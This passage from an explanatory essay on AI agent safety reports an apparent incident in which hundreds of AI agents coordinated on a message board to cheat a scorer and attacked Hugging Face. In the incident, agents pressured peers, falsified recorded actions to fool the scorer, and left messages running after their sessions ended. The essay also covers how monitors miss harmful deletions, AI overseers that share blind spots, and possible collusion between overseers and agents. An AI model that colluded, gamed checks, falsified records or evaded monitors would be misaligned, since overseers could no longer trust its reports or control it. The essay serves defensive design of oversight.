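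The figure of 700 out of 1,200 covers only agents that had found the message board, usually after an impossible task had set them looking for a way to cheat, so it doesn't show that 58% of AI agents in general would join such an attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, however, over 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but also as useful to the group's research into cheating, and they showed a general inclination to help their "peers".

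The incident doesn't show how much the shared model contributed. The agents ran on more than one model, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that, according to OpenAI, was the main driver. Different models therefore didn't keep the groups apart, though both models came from one company. The agents also shared a test, a scorer and a reason to cheat. Separating these causes would require repeating the test with other companies' models, or with no way for the agents to communicate.

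The evidence about the shared channel is stronger. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a very long run. When one agent found something useful, hundreds of others could build on it within hours. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and at times pressured them heavily. This resembles the persuasion in Nagaraj and Lee's model, except that no outside attacker had compromised the first agent.

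Some agents in the group also became central coordinators, which nobody had planned. One agent sent about 10% of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The attack faded after it had produced little that was useful for fooling the scorer and after many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators had identified. The time limit on each run therefore seems to have worked as a barrier, although it took effect days too late to protect Hugging Face.

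The incident also shows why a monitor needs its own source of evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. All the cases they saw were small in scale, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, never about fooling people. But a human reviewer who relied on those records would have been misled too.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

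A robotaxi can do only a few things, and a simple program can check most of them by detecting whether something solid is in the way. An agent with access to a company's code can do far more, and the same command may be harmless in one place and do severe damage in another. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent that switches from deleting in a scratch copy to deleting in the main copy at the same rate, so a monitor that counts deletions detects nothing unusual. Fixed rules still work for narrow cases, such as refusing payments above a set amount, but nobody can write a rule for every harmful email.

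Cars also take up space, so a stopped robotaxi blocks only the street it is in, and an attacker would need thousands of them in a city to close it. Agents have no such physical limit. Waymo needed years to reach 4,000 cars, whereas OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments. The closest equivalent to a traffic-density threshold would be a limit on how many agents can run at once or use one outside service, which an operator would have to set deliberately.

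The biggest difference between self-driving cars and AI agents may be in how safely they can be stopped. A robotaxi can stop at the kerb, which is a stable state that engineers can define in advance and test. An agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database may leave two incomplete copies. An agent's effects may also continue after it is halted. In the July incident, agents set up automatic messages that would report back to the group after their own runs had ended. An operator would need to define a safe stop for each kind of task. For example, the agent could finish or undo its current step, and the operator could then cancel its passwords and anything it had left running.

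Software agents are easier to safeguard than self-driving cars in some ways. Engineers can put copies of an agent through the same situation 10,000 times, which would take a fleet of cars months. They can also restore many damaged files from a backup, and switching an agent to another company's model costs far less than building a second driving system.

Several protections for self-driving cars also work for AI agents with little change, because they limit permissions and don't depend on features of vehicles. An operator can give each agent its own password, cap what one account may do in an hour, and release a new model version to a few agents first. A staged release would still miss a fault that appears only when many agents interact, perhaps among 4,000 agents but not among 40. In the July incident, an agent's behaviour depended heavily on whether it had encountered the others.

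### AI systems as overseers

People can't read 70,000 messages as agents send them, so other AI systems will probably do much of the monitoring. Karnofsky gives several reasons why this might work. An AI overseer may notice security holes that people would miss, and developers can train it for a different goal from the agents it checks. For instance, they can reward an agent for answers that people rate highly, and reward the overseer for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading. He also cites research in which an AI trained to criticise its own answers helped people rate them more accurately, so even an overseer built on the same model has some value.

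But such an overseer may share the agent's faults. When Kim and colleagues used language models to grade other models' exam answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company or family. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that, in AI safety generally, using several safeguards works only to the extent that they don't fail together.

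As with Byzantine agreement among cars, the number of separate designs matters more than the number of votes. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 task out of 1,000 and an independent overseer misses 1 mistake in 100. One task in 100,000 then goes wrong unnoticed. If the overseer runs on the same model as the agent, and is blind to 30% of its mistakes and misses 1 in 100 of the rest, about 1 task in 3,300 goes wrong unnoticed. Using ten such overseers would barely help, because they would all have the same blind spots. With a single overseer on a different model that is blind to only 10% of the agent's mistakes, the rate would fall to about 1 in 9,200.

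Overseers might also side with the agents they watch. Karnofsky warned in 2022 that AI systems might coordinate against people, and suggested making this difficult by using systems that differ enough from each other, including some with deliberately limited abilities. OpenAI's agents weren't overseers, so their behaviour doesn't show that an overseer would have joined the attack, but it suggests keeping overseers off any channel where the agents can write to them freely. Overseers would still have to read the agents' work, which can contain persuasion.

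Karnofsky also saw a problem that using different models doesn't solve. If an overseer says that an agent is cheating and the agent denies it, a person has to decide which is right, and the argument may be too technical for them to follow. For irreversible acts, the operator can avoid this problem by treating any disagreement as a refusal. This wastes time whenever the overseer is wrong. If 10,000 agents each request one such act a day and the overseer wrongly objects to 1% of the requests, somebody has to review 100 harmless requests a day.

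Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a grader's errors separately for each model it grades, using questions with known answers. An operator can test an overseer in a similar way by mixing real mistakes from its agents with sound work and counting how many of the mistakes the overseer approves. Invented mistakes would be easier to use, but they could make the overseer look more reliable than it is because they might leave out the mistakes it would also make.
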